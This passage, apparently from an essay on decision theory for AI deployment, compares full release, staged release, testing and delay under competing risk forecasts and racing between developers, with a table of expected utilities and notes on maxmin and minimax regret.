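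If the two systems' risks are independent, the chance that neither causes a catastrophe is 81%. Deploying then has an expected utility of 0.81 − 0.19 × 19 = −2.8, which is worse than holding back. If both systems would fail in exactly the same circumstances, deploying the second adds no danger and gains the benefit, so its expected utility is −1. The argument for deploying therefore works when the risks are shared but not when they are independent.

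The argument also works if a safer system would keep a more dangerous one off the market. Suppose the rival's system has a 20% risk, and the rival would abandon it if the developer deployed first. Deploying would then be worth −1, compared with −3.8 for letting the rival deploy instead. A developer that relies on this argument should have evidence that its system is safer and that customers would choose it over the rival's. Otherwise, deploying may just encourage the rival to deploy sooner.

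Every developer can make this argument about the others, so all of them may deploy systems that none would have deployed alone. A single company can do little about this, because it may lose customers by holding back without reducing the risk. Mengesha and colleagues think that competition usually overcomes voluntary restraint unless someone can verify and enforce it. They note that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy makes any slowdown conditional on rivals taking measures that others can verify. A regulator could remove the excuse by holding all developers to the same rule, but it might have no power over those in other countries.

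### Full release, staged release, testing or delay

A developer usually has more options than releasing a system to everyone or abandoning it. Suppose the developer in the running example could first run the imperfect test considered earlier, which raises an alarm 80% of the time if the 20% forecast is right and 10% of the time otherwise. The delay would mean a loss of 0.1, and the developer would abandon the system if there were an alarm. It could also wait much longer, at a loss of 0.4, until research has established which forecast is right.

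In a staged release, the developer first gives the system to 10% of its customers, then withdraws it if it sees warning signs and otherwise releases it to everyone. Suppose the first customers' experience is as informative as the test. The value of a staged release then depends on whether the danger grows with the number of customers or is fully present as soon as the first ones get access.

| Option | If 0.12% is right | If 20% is right | Expected utility |
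|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0.98 | −3.00 | 0.58 |
| Staged release, danger grows with use | 0.89 | −0.84 | 0.72 |
| Staged release, full danger from the start | 0.89 | −3.58 | 0.44 |
| Test first | 0.78 | −0.70 | 0.63 |
| Wait for a definite answer | 0.58 | −0.40 | 0.48 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under expected utility theory, the staged release is the best choice if the danger grows with use, and the test is best if it does not. Under maxmin, the best choice is still no release, because every other option is worth less than 0 if the 20% forecast is right. Minimax regret, which minimises how far a choice can fall short of the best option, favours waiting, which is never more than 0.40 worse than the best.

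The company may not need exact weights to choose. If a staged release is unsafe, a full release is best only when the 20% forecast has less than about 8% of the weight. Testing is best from there up to about 40%, waiting from 40% to 59%, and no release above that. Three directors who gave that forecast 10%, 20% and 35% of the weight could therefore all vote to test first. If they had considered only a full release or none, the first two would have voted to deploy and the third against.

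These ranges depend on the assumed accuracy of the test and the loss from delay, which a rival's plans can increase. A company should therefore estimate both before committing to testing.

OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-5.3-Codex make most sense as protection against misuse, since fewer opportunities to use the model at scale mean fewer attacks. Two advisers might agree that the risk of catastrophe is 2% and still disagree about a staged release, because one is worried about misuse and the other about a system that escapes human control. The company should therefore ask its advisers how they expect a catastrophe to start, as well as how probable they think it is.
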